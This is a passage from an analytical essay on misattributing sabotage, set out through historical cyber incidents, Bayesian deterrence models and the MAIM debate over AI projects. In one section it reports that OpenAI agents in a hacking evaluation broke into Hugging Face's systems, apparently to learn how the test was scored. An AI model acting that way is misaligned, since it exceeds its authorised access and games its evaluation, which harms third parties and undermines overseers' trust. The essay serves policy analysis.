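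Antiy supports this by citing the timing, the researchers' dramatic language, which included the word "nightmare", and SentinelOne's government contracts and links to American agencies. This evidence is consistent with either a deliberate signal or researchers presenting years of work at a security conference in terms that would attract attention. Antiy offers no evidence that anyone in the American government asked for the analysis or chose its date. Antiy also has its own interests, since it competes in the same industry and complains that a 2023 SentinelOne report singled it out by name.

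Whatever its purpose, the disclosure could have unsettled Iranian engineers. Zero Day calls the discovery a reminder to them that nothing in their program is safe from digital sabotage. The subject was still current. NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, broadcast as the two governments were preparing to sign another 60-day ceasefire, discussed cyber sabotage alongside the open war.

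Antiy has a stronger case when it disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. It points out that preparations for Stuxnet had also begun by 2005 and that Stuxnet became public only in 2010. Zero Day agrees that the two operations developed at about the same time.

SentinelOne hints at an American connection without asserting one, whereas Antiy treats American authorship as a fact. SentinelOne's early comparison had found partial matches with three programs, one of them a Chinese package that engineers use to design buildings. From this Antiy inferred a wider plan to undermine an enemy's bridges, dams and water systems. Symantec later confirmed two targets, both simulation programs suited to modelling explosions, and the Chinese package was not one of them. Antiy, an expert firm with accurate but incomplete evidence, had seen a broader threat to infrastructure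 than the later analysis supports.

Antiy also argues that when something designed with corrupted software fails, investigators will first suspect the designer, the materials or the builders. That is probably right, and the Iranian engineers' reaction at Natanz supports it. But each disclosure of such sabotage makes this a little less likely. Engineers who have read about fast16 know that a failure from years ago could have been sabotage, and some governments may now re-examine old failures and mistake accidents for attacks.

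### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq

Hackers broke into American military networks in February 1998, in an incident known as Solar Sunrise, while the United States was moving forces to the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq. American officials had some basis for suspecting Iraq. It had a motive, the timing fitted, and some of the intrusions had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. But hackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the use of a Gulf provider was weak evidence of Iraqi involvement, and the hackers turned out to include teenagers in California.

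The FBI searched the homes of two Californian teenagers on 25 February, about three weeks after the intrusions began. In March the Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had been guiding them. Three weeks is quick for a case of this kind, partly because the culprits lived in the United States and a friendly country, where police could search their homes. Even so, the strike team that Baliga and colleagues describe had already gone to Abu Dhabi.

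The team found no Iraqi hackers to attack. But if the culprits had been in a country that would not cooperate, the suspicion could have lasted throughout the crisis with Iraq.

### An attack made to look North Korean

Someone deliberately framed another party for a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February, during the opening ceremony, malware disrupted the organisers' computers. It took down the official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets, and interfered with the wireless network. Technicians restored most services by the next morning.

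North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had attacked South Korean networks before, and parts of the malware resembled code used by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Other similarities pointed towards China, and security companies disagreed about who was responsible. Then researchers at the Russian firm Kaspersky examined a hidden record that programming tools leave in a finished file. The record matched a known Lazarus program almost exactly, but it described older tools than those used to build the new malware. Somebody had copied it from the North Korean program to mislead investigators.

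On 24 February, about two weeks after the attack, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the national flag over doping. American prosecutors did not charge officers of a Russian military intelligence unit with this attack and several others until October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

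A false accusation could have done damage because North and South Korea were using the Games to improve relations, with a joint women's ice hockey team and a visit by Kim Jong Un's sister. South Korea did not publicly blame the North, and the diplomacy continued. It is hard to tell how much doubts about the evidence contributed to this restraint, because the government also had strong political reasons not to accuse its guests.

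The case partly supports the worry about false flags. The forgery briefly misled some experts but does not seem to have led any government to act against North Korea. Once investigators found the forgery, it also gave them new evidence, since only a deliberate attacker would have planted a false record.

### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Few people thought it was an accident, because several explosions occurred at separate places on the same day. Swedish investigators confirmed traces of explosives in November, but it was still unclear who had placed them.

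Governments suspected the states they already opposed. An adviser to the Ukrainian president called the explosions a Russian attack, and the American energy secretary said Russia seemed to be to blame. President Putin accused "Anglo-Saxons" within days, and the Russian defence ministry later named the British navy. Each accusation came before any investigation had identified a culprit.

Sweden, Denmark and Germany investigated separately. Russia wanted an international inquiry, but its proposal won only three votes in the UN Security Council in March 2023, and the other twelve members abstained. Russia could therefore dismiss the European findings as the work of hostile governments, much as the United States had ignored Spain's finding on the *Maine*. In February 2024 Sweden closed its case for lack of jurisdiction, and Denmark closed its own after concluding that there had been sabotage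 but not enough grounds to prosecute anyone.

German prosecutors continued investigating. They suspect that a group of Ukrainians sailed from Rostock on a rented yacht and that divers placed the explosives. In June 2024, about 21 months after the explosions, Germany obtained an arrest warrant for a Ukrainian diving instructor. Polish police detained him in September 2025, but a Warsaw court refused to extradite him. The judge reasoned that the operation was a legitimate act of war if Ukraine had ordered it. Italy arrested another Ukrainian, Serhii Kuznietsov, and handed him over to Germany in November 2025. German prosecutors consider him a coordinator of the operation, but he denies involvement.

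Germany's Federal Court of Justice kept Kuznietsov in custody in December 2025 and considered it highly likely that a foreign state had ordered the operation. Custody requires strong suspicion, a lower standard than a criminal conviction. The Ukrainian government has denied responsibility. If the prosecutors are right, the officials who first pointed to Russia suspected the wrong state.

That mistake had limited consequences. Little gas was at stake in the short term, since Russia had already stopped deliveries through the older pipelines and the newer ones had never entered service. The countries that suspected Russia were already imposing sanctions on it and arming Ukraine, so the suspicion changed little. The German inquiry raised a different difficulty because its suspects came from Ukraine, which Germany was helping to defend. Germany continued its support. A government with a strong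 enough reason to keep a relationship can pursue suspects through the courts without treating the state behind them as an enemy.

### An intrusion with no rival behind it

A search for hostile states would not have found the culprit in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

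The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored. No government had ordered the operation, and OpenAI had not intended it.

An investigator who starts by asking which rival would benefit from an attack could easily blame the wrong culprit in a case like this. Companies and researchers around the world use Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service would have had plausible reasons to break in. The investigator would have had little reason to suspect a scoring system in another company's test.

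The answer came quickly partly because OpenAI could examine its own agents' activity and then published its finding. A secret military laboratory whose agents had escaped from a test would have the same records but much less reason to publish them. If the victim was in a rival state, admitting the accident would also reveal the secret program. The laboratory, the only party able to correct the mistake, might then say nothing, at least until the victim seemed ready to retaliate.

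### How long the right answer took

| Case | Best-supported answer | Time to reach it | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast16, from 2005 | Sabotage, author unconfirmed | More than 20 years | Researchers studying an old file, with help from AI |
| Natanz centrifuges, from 2007 | Stuxnet | About three years | The malware spread beyond the plant |
| Natanz blackout, 2021 | Sabotage, probably by Israel | About a day | An obvious explosion and a known enemy |
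| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Teenagers in California and Israel | About three weeks | A police investigation |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks unofficially, 32 months to charges | Intelligence and analysis of the malware |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | A Ukrainian group, according to German prosecutors | About 21 months to the first warrant | A criminal investigation |
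| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's own agents | Nine days | OpenAI's examination of its agents |

Four of the seven victims had an answer within six weeks, if an unofficial one counts for the Olympics. The victims of the two attacks that looked like technical failures took years longer, because they were not looking for a culprit. A developer whose training run was spoiled without visible signs of intrusion would have the same problem.

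How much a delay in identifying the culprit matters depends on how soon a government feels it has to act. The Nord Stream investigators took almost two years to name a suspect, but no government is known to have retaliated militarily for the explosions in that time. The Solar Sunrise investigators needed only three weeks, but the United States had already sent a team abroad because it was preparing for a possible war. In 2021 Iran announced its response within two days, and a faster investigation would not have changed it because Iran had already decided who was to blame.

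Intelligence agencies may also know the culprit well before prosecutors can prove it in court, as they apparently did after the Olympics. A government deciding whether to retaliate would use the earlier answer. That shortens the delay, but the government may then act on evidence that nobody outside it has been able to check.

These times are probably shorter than usual, because a plausible answer was eventually found in every case here. Some acts of sabotage must still be mistaken for accidents, and some false accusations may never have been corrected. Fast16 was undiscovered until 2026, and only a leaked list and a forgotten file revealed it.

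## How suspicion divides among possible culprits

A government that must respond before it knows why a program failed has to divide its suspicion among the explanations it can think of. The probabilities it assigns to them must add up to 100 per cent, so evidence that makes one explanation more likely makes the others, taken together, less likely. Baliga and colleagues built their model of deterrence around this fact. The same reasoning helps show what happens to an innocent state when nobody has considered the real culprit.

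### A model with several possible attackers

The model is a game between one defender and several potential attackers. Chance may give one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. The signal is everything the defender learns about the event, such as where an intrusion came from or the style of any malicious code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened, and the defender never retaliates after it. Every other signal is at least as likely after an attack as without one, but accidents can produce it too. The unexplained collapse of Ardia's training run would be such a signal.

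Once a signal has arrived, the probability that attacker *i* is guilty is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\gamma\,p_i\,\pi_i}{n\,\pi_0+\gamma\sum_j p_j\,(\pi_j-\pi_0)}.$$

- *β<sub>i</sub>* is the defender's belief, after the signal, that attacker *i* attacked.
- *γ* is the probability that some attacker gets an opportunity.
- *n* is the number of potential attackers, who are all equally likely to get it.
- *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that attacker *i* attacks if it gets the opportunity.
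- *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of this signal if attacker *i* has attacked.
- *π<sub>0</sub>* is the probability of this signal if nobody has attacked.
- The sum runs over all the attackers, with *j* standing for each of them in turn.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence. The numerator reflects how likely attacker *i* was to attack and produce this signal, and the denominator reflects how likely the signal was from any source, including an accident.

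The rule for retaliation is the earlier threshold, *L*/(*G* + *L*), in different symbols. Baliga and colleagues give the defender a benefit *y* for retaliating and subtract 1 if the target is innocent, so *G* equals *y* and *L* equals 1 − *y*. The defender therefore retaliates against attacker *i* when *β<sub>i</sub>* exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.3, it must be more than 70 per cent sure that *i* is guilty.

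### Why one aggressive state makes the others bolder

Suppose Ardia has two possible attackers, Belmark and a third state called Corvia. Half the time, one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it is equally likely to be either. Each uses 20 per cent of its opportunities. An attack by either state produces an unexplained failure 60 per cent of the time, and such a failure occurs 10 per cent of the time without an attack. After an unexplained failure, the formula gives a 20 per cent chance that Belmark attacked, a 20 per cent chance that Corvia did, and a 60 per cent chance that nobody did.

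Now suppose Belmark becomes more aggressive and uses 60 per cent of its opportunities. After the same failure, the chance that Belmark is guilty rises to 45 per cent, and the chance that Corvia is guilty falls to 15 per cent, even though Corvia's behaviour has not changed.

Corvia also has less reason to refrain from attacking. In the model, a state attacks if it would gain more than it expects to lose from the extra retaliation the attack brings. Ardia now suspects Corvia less after any given failure, so smaller gains are enough to make Corvia attack. Corvia might suffer more retaliation overall than before, because Belmark is causing more incidents and Ardia sometimes blames Corvia for them. But Corvia cannot prevent those mistakes by holding back, so they do not deter it.

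Corvia's extra attacks then take some suspicion off Belmark, which makes Belmark bolder in turn. This feedback is limited because suspicion depends mainly on how aggressive the attackers are compared with each other. If Belmark and Corvia both doubled their attacks, neither would find it easier to hide behind the other, and Ardia would be less inclined to blame an accident. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own.

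The model also predicts which states other attackers will imitate. Aggressive states are attractive to imitate because the defender already suspects them. Less obviously, so are states whose attacks are easy to identify. Their real attacks usually leave clear evidence, so a defender is more likely to believe clear evidence that points to them.

Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians or could have worked for another country that made its traffic look Chinese. The United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues suggest that China's reputation may protect it in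 such cases, because everyone knows that others have reason to frame it.

These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for its main result, that one state's aggression makes others attack more often. They show that attackers hide behind more likely suspects and that victims worry about this. To support the main result, researchers would need to compare how often states attacked before and after a rival became more aggressive, which Baliga and colleagues do not attempt.

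### How better attribution can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in a defender's information about who attacked it lead to more attacks, because attackers respond to what the defender can learn. For a given number of attacks, more information still makes retaliation more accurate.

In one of their examples, the United States cannot always distinguish North Korean attacks from false alarms, and in equilibrium North Korea attacks 25 per cent of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use, which they find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea is responsible. When an incident looks North Korean but the code is missing, they are more inclined than before to think it is a false alarm, and the chance of retaliation falls from two-thirds to one-third. North Korea's attack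 rate rises to 33 per cent.

Detecting more attacks can have a similar effect if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran facing Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliating only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it had missed, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Because some of those attacks look Israeli, Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, even though it now detects every Israeli attack.

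Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making culprits harder to identify. A defender can even benefit from missing an attack that it would otherwise blame on the wrong party. These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's information is, since an improvement that nobody else knows about can only help the defender.

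Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should usually retaliate more after clear evidence than it would otherwise want to. It may do better to retaliate less after ambiguous evidence. In their example, the chance of retaliation rises from 50 to 75 per cent after the strongest signal and falls from 50 per cent to zero after a weaker one. The policy deters so many attacks that the weaker signal becomes more likely to be a false alarm.

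This advice is useful for a state whose only signal is an unexplained failure. But the model measures success mainly by how few attacks occur, and the game ends after the defender retaliates, so it doesn't directly address whether a mistaken strike would start a war. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky give an invented example of how that might happen. Iranian hackers steal American plans for a fighter jet through a server in China. The United States blames China and disables some of its military networks, China attacks the power grid around Washington, and an American missile strike kills two dozen Chinese coders. They say that each element of the scenario has occurred in one form or another.

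Baliga and colleagues also suggest the opposite possibility as a subject for further research, but do not analyse it. A state that suffers a mistaken strike may not retaliate if it cannot work out who struck it, and the conflict may end there. If Ardia disabled a Belmark data centre and left no trace, Belmark's own difficulty with attribution could prevent further escalation.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot prove it. Such signals sometimes deter the attacker, but in one equilibrium the defender gains by luring the attacker into more attacks. A rival therefore cannot assume that a state's statements about its own capabilities are meant to prevent conflict.

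*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) considers a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate. A low voting threshold makes both retaliation after a real attack and escalation after a false alarm more likely. Suppose four Ardian ministers judge independently, and each recognises a real attack 80 per cent of the time and mistakes an accident for one 10 per cent of the time. If two votes are enough, they retaliate after 97 per cent of real attacks and about 5 per cent of accidents. If all four must agree, the figures fall to 41 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Ministers who rely on the same intelligence briefing will often make the same mistake, so real governments would gain less protection from a unanimous vote.

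### Doubt about whether blame will hurt

The blame game of Edwards and colleagues has only one potential attacker, and the victim's main doubt is whether blaming it will do any good. An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for example because the victim can hit back or because exposure would damage its position abroad. A victim that does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame it if

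$$v>\frac{C-S}{g+C}.$$

Here *v* is the victim's belief that the attacker is vulnerable, *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the cost of blaming one that is not, and *S* is the cost of saying nothing. (Edwards and colleagues write *n* for this last cost. Their conclusion also prints a different formula, apparently by mistake, since this is the one that follows from the payoffs.)

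Suppose *g* is 2 and *C* is 4. If Ardia loses 1 by staying silent, it should blame Belmark when it is more than 50 per cent sure that blame will hurt. If a newspaper reveals the lost training run and the loss from silence rises to 3, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. If Ardia loses nothing by staying silent, the threshold is *C*/(*g* + *C*), which has the same form as the threshold for retaliation.

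Both models imply that better attribution has limits as a way to prevent attacks. In the blame game, better attribution does not deter an attacker that blame cannot hurt. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim can more reliably deter a vulnerable attacker by reducing the attacker's gains from an attack or increasing its losses from blame. They also find that a state much worse at attribution than its rival is a likely victim, and may attack first because it has little to lose. They argue that peace would be more stable if both sides became better informed.

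The blame game also explains why a government might hold one party responsible for another's attack. When the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable, because Hamas governed the territory and could restrain the group. This can work if the blamed party has some control over the attacker. Punishing Belmark for a guardian's acts could not work for Ardia, because Belmark could not stop them.

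The 2020 model is more useful for a government facing an unexplained failure because it includes accidents and more than one suspect. But in both models the victim knows who all the possible culprits are.

### Three failures and a missing suspect

This example uses invented figures to show what happens when the victim's list of possible culprits is incomplete. Ardia's government thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that Belmark is running a sabotage campaign against Ardia's AI project, and a 97 per cent chance that any failures will be accidents. From experience, it expects its investigators to find no cause in 10 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of sabotage cases. A training run then fails, and the investigators find no cause.

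Ardia can multiply each initial probability by the chance that the inquiry would find nothing. This gives 0.018 for sabotage (0.03 × 0.6) and 0.097 for accidents (0.97 × 0.1). Sabotage accounts for 0.018 of the total of 0.115, so Ardia should now put the chance that Belmark is guilty at 16 per cent. This is the formula from the 2020 model, with 0.03 in place of *γp<sub>i</sub>*/*n*, the prior probability of an attack.

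If two more runs fail without explanation, and the failures are independent, Ardia multiplies by the same chances after each one. Its belief that Belmark is guilty rises to 53 per cent after the second failure and 87 per cent after the third. With *y* at 0.3, Ardia retaliates when that belief exceeds 70 per cent, which happens only after the third failure.

Now suppose Ardia also considers a guardian. It gives a guardian's campaign a 3 per cent chance, leaves Belmark's at 3 per cent, and lowers the chance of accidents to 94 per cent. It expects inquiries to find no cause in 60 per cent of the guardian's interdictions, the same as for Belmark's sabotage. After three failures, Ardia puts the chance that Belmark is guilty at only 47 per cent and does not retaliate. If Ardia has only heard a rumour of a guardian and gives its campaign a 0.3 per cent chance, with accidents at 96.7 per cent, it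 puts the chance that Belmark is guilty at 80 per cent and still retaliates.

| Unexplained failures | Belmark's guilt if Ardia does not consider a guardian | With a 0.3% chance of a guardian | With a 3% chance of a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Two | 53% | 50% | 35% |
| Three | 87% | 80% | 47% |

A state that overlooks a possible culprit therefore puts more blame on the ones it does consider. If a guardian caused the failures, Ardia could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still attack an innocent state because it had not considered the true explanation.

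When a government overlooks a possible culprit, the number of failures affects where that culprit's share of the blame goes. After one failure, a government that initially gave the guardian a 3 per cent chance would think it 14 per cent likely to be responsible. A government that never considered the guardian would assign about 12 of those 14 percentage points to accidents and only 2 to Belmark. After three failures, the first government would think the guardian 47 per cent likely to be responsible, and the second would assign about 40 of those 47 points to Belmark. If a hidden guardian acted once, Ardia would probably blame bad luck, but each further interdiction would make it suspect Belmark more.

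A rumour changes little because unexplained failures do not help Ardia distinguish the guardian from Belmark. Each one counts equally against both, so if Ardia starts out thinking Belmark ten times as likely as the guardian, it will still think so after any number of failures. To bring Belmark's share down to 70 per cent after three failures, Ardia would have to start with at least a 0.8 per cent chance of a guardian, more than a quarter of the chance it gives to Belmark. If it started at 1.3 per cent or more, no number of unexplained failures would lead it to strike. If Belmark knew this, it could sabotage Ardia's runs with little fear of a strike, as Corvia could when suspicion fell on somebody else.

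Better investigators would not solve the problem of the missing suspect. If they failed to find a cause in only 5 per cent of accidents, unexplained accidents would be rarer, but each unexplained failure would count more heavily against Belmark. Without a guardian on the list of suspects, belief in Belmark's guilt after one such failure would be 27 per cent instead of 16.

### What the example leaves out

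The assumption that the failures are independent has a large effect. One faulty batch of chips might cause three runs on the same cluster to fail, and investigators who cannot explain the first failure may be unable to explain the next two. Suppose that after one unexplained accident, the chance that the next accident is also unexplained rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If the figures for sabotage stay the same, belief in Belmark's guilt after three failures is only 21 per cent. A government that treated connected failures as separate evidence could therefore overestimate the chance of sabotage and go to war over a hardware fault.

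The example also assumes that the guardian and Belmark are equally good at hiding their work, but a superintelligent guardian might be much better. If investigators never found the cause of its interdictions, an initial 0.3 per cent chance of a guardian would be enough that, after three failures, belief in Belmark's guilt would be 62 per cent instead of 87, below the threshold for retaliation. So a rumour could matter after all, but only if Ardia also believed that the guardian left no traces and took this into account.

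The example ignores what unseen parties might do next, which Dam (2026) examines in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. Dam's subject is the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should immediately destroy any other it detects in space. Of sixteen earlier treatments of this kind of decision, ten assume that everyone knows who the players are. Dam notes that the models of Baliga and colleagues and of Edwards and colleagues also assume this.

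In Dam's own model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found another agent and can strike it, cooperate with it or do neither. Suppose one of these choices is best if no unseen party acts. That choice remains best, whatever else the agent believes, only if the chance that an unseen party will act is below a threshold. With no further assumptions, the threshold is always less than 50 per cent. In one example, the agent faces a known aggressor over three periods and can expect to survive into 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The threshold is then 44.5 per cent. With two hundred further periods, it falls to 3.9 per cent, because an unseen party has much longer to help or harm the agent. Above the threshold, striking may still be best, but some beliefs about the unseen parties would make another choice better.

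This supports the view that a small chance of an unknown actor need not change a short-term decision, although it could matter a great deal in a long rivalry. But Dam's agent knows that its list may be incomplete. A government that has never imagined a guardian would not allow for one unless it reserved some probability for causes it had not thought of. In the example, setting aside 3 per cent for "somebody else" would protect Belmark just as much as setting aside 3 per cent for a guardian, provided Ardia expected the unknown party's sabotage to be as hard to explain as the guardian's.

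Real governments would also have more evidence than a count of unexplained failures. Ardia would know how many runs had succeeded, and might have spies in Belmark or learn that Belmark's runs were failing too. It might also be unable to say whether its initial suspicion of Belmark was 1 per cent or 10 per cent. With no guardian on the list, three failures would raise a suspicion of 1 per cent to 69 per cent, just short of the threshold, and a suspicion of 10 per cent to 96 per cent.

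## How states would read the failure of an AI project

How much Ardia should suspect Belmark after an unexplained failure depends on how much it suspected Belmark before, and on how often training runs fail without explanation or attack. For AI projects, both the prior suspicion and the failure rate are probably high. Ardia's leaders have heard strategists predict that rivals will sabotage each other's AI, so they already suspect Belmark. But their engineers know that large training runs often break down, so an accident should not surprise them.

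### Why large training runs break down

Each chip in a training run does part of the calculation and keeps exchanging results with the others, so a single failure can stop all of them. Engineers therefore save copies of the model at regular intervals. When a chip fails, they replace it and restart from the latest copy.

Meta published unusually detailed figures on training interruptions in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Training of the largest model, on 16,384 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, including 47 planned stops. The 419 unplanned stops came about once every three hours, and Meta traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all of the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. At the same failure rate per chip, training on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, although hardware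 and software may have improved since then.

Engineers can see these stops and usually explain them. Silent data corruption, in which a defective or worn chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, is harder to deal with. Because the chips share their results, the wrong number can spread through the model before anyone notices. Meta blamed silent corruption for only six of its 419 unplanned stops, but it could count only the cases it caught. In its 2023 report on its first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

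Sometimes engineers fix a problem without learning what caused it. While Google was training PaLM, a language model it described in 2022, the measure of the model's errors jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The jumps did not recur, and Google completed the model. When the engineers fed the same data to a different saved copy of the model, they saw no jump, so the data alone had not caused the problem.

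Ardia's failure is worse than this, because its model collapses again after every restart. This suggests a fault in the saved copies, the software or the data, but the fault could still be an accident. A run can also finish without a visible fault and produce a worse model than its owner expected, and then it may be unclear whether anything went wrong.

### Cover for a saboteur, excuse for an innocent rival

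Faults like these would help a saboteur. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that two identical training runs can turn out differently and that results are hard to predict even without bugs. An attacker could poison the training data, corrupt the numbers that make up the model, make chips fail more often, or disrupt the software that handles faulty chips. Meta's run depended on such software, so an attack on it could turn routine faults into a serious failure even though each fault was genuine.

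The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would stay hidden for long. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025), named after the strategy's central idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction", argues that developers track a model's performance closely and would plausibly notice interference long before training ended. They could then return to a copy from before the attack. This is a good reason to think that sabotage would delay Ardia's project by weeks rather than destroy it. But engineers who notice a drop in performance still have to find out why it happened, and Google's engineers noticed every jump in PaLM's errors without establishing the cause.

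Careful design can make the cause easier to find. Google built its Gemini training system so that it could repeat a calculation exactly, which helped engineers identify chips that had given wrong answers. Ardia could do the same. If a suspect chip kept making the same mistake on a test bench, Ardia would have strong evidence of a hardware fault and could stop suspecting Belmark. If the chip worked perfectly, the remaining explanations would be a temporary fault or an intruder.

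Frequent unexplained faults also make a state less likely to blame an innocent rival. In the previous section's example, three unexplained failures raised Ardia's suspicion of Belmark from 3 to 87 per cent. If investigators failed to explain 30 per cent of accidents instead of 10, the same three failures would raise it only to 20 per cent, whether or not Belmark was guilty.

This protection works only if the people making the decision know how often training fails. An engineer who has restarted a run hundreds of times will suspect another fault first. A minister may hear about the project for the first time in months on the day it collapses, and find it hard to believe that the nation's most important program failed by chance.

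### Why strategists expect sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues give the best-known argument that rivals will attack each other's AI projects. It has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, and might even defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would also endanger everyone else.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its owner to keep control.
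4. They are able to do so, because data centres are large, exposed and hard to defend, and AI companies' computer security is weak.
5. Any state that tries to get far ahead must expect somebody to disable its project, and this may deter it from trying.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. As evidence that states consider such attacks, it notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, so the example also shows a government choosing to live with a program it feared.

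Under the theory, attackers would start quietly and escalate if that fails. The table follows the steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The last column, which is an inference, lists innocent events that a victim could mistake for each step.

| Step | Example | Innocent event it could resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | None, since the project keeps working |
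| Covert sabotage | Corrupting data or making chips fail more often | Hardware faults, bad data or an unlucky run |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply | Equipment failure or a power cut |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre with missiles | Almost none |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | None |

States are therefore most likely to misattribute a failure at the step where the theory expects attacks to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in some covert attacks because they would leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. But such attacks would cause more trouble if the victim blamed an innocent rival instead of a fault in its chips.

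In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate on deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney suggests that China might covertly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. The police might then arrest the criminals without ever learning who had paid them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of something larger. This could help after a real attack, since Ardia would know that Belmark wanted only to stop one training run. After an accident, however, Ardia's certainty that Belmark was willing to sabotage the project would give it one more reason to think Belmark had done so.

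### Why Ardia could not rule Belmark out

Ardia could dismiss some of its suspicions if it knew what would provoke an attack. Suppose both states understood that Belmark would sabotage only a project that had passed a certain point. If Ardia's run failed well before that point, Belmark would have had little reason to interfere.

Critics doubt that such a point exists. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence by small steps, none of which clearly warrants a response. MIRI makes a similar objection and quotes a reply by Hendrycks, who proposes one clear threshold, the moment when thousands of AIs take over AI research without human help. He expects this stage to last for months and be visible to rivals. MIRI answers that others think the stage could pass too quickly for anyone to respond, and that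 the shift to automated research is already happening gradually. Ardia should be less suspicious of failures before the threshold if Hendrycks is right. But if MIRI is right, a cautious rival would want to act earlier, and Ardia would have to take the possibility of sabotage seriously at every stage.

Belmark may also be wrong about how far Ardia has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service. The United States sees the stockpiling, wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages the service. China retaliates, and the conflict grows. Arnold thinks such mistakes are likely because governments can count chips and data centres but cannot easily see a new algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1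 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

In Arnold's example, a state misjudges a rival's progress, and real sabotage follows. Such mistakes also make misattribution more likely. Even if Ardia's leaders knew that their model was mediocre and that nobody needed to stop it, they could not conclude that Belmark had left it alone, because Belmark might have thought the model was much better. AI Frontiers adds that states have reason to spread false information about their progress, which would make such mistakes more common.

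Technical evidence may not settle who is to blame either. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so an attack might convincingly appear to come from the wrong state. They also ask whom a victim should punish if a swarm of AI programs with no clear operator attacks it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can carry out an attack that nobody ordered.

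The same article describes an alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, strengthen its defences and make its AI projects harder for others to understand. The article calls this risky. It would be especially dangerous after a false alarm, because a government that had publicly promised to retaliate would find it harder to wait for its engineers to investigate. Secrecy would also make rivals more likely to misjudge the projects.

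### The reply that attribution does not matter

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on attribution because it does not depend on retaliation. The threat is that somebody will disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, and a government can fear this without knowing who would do it.

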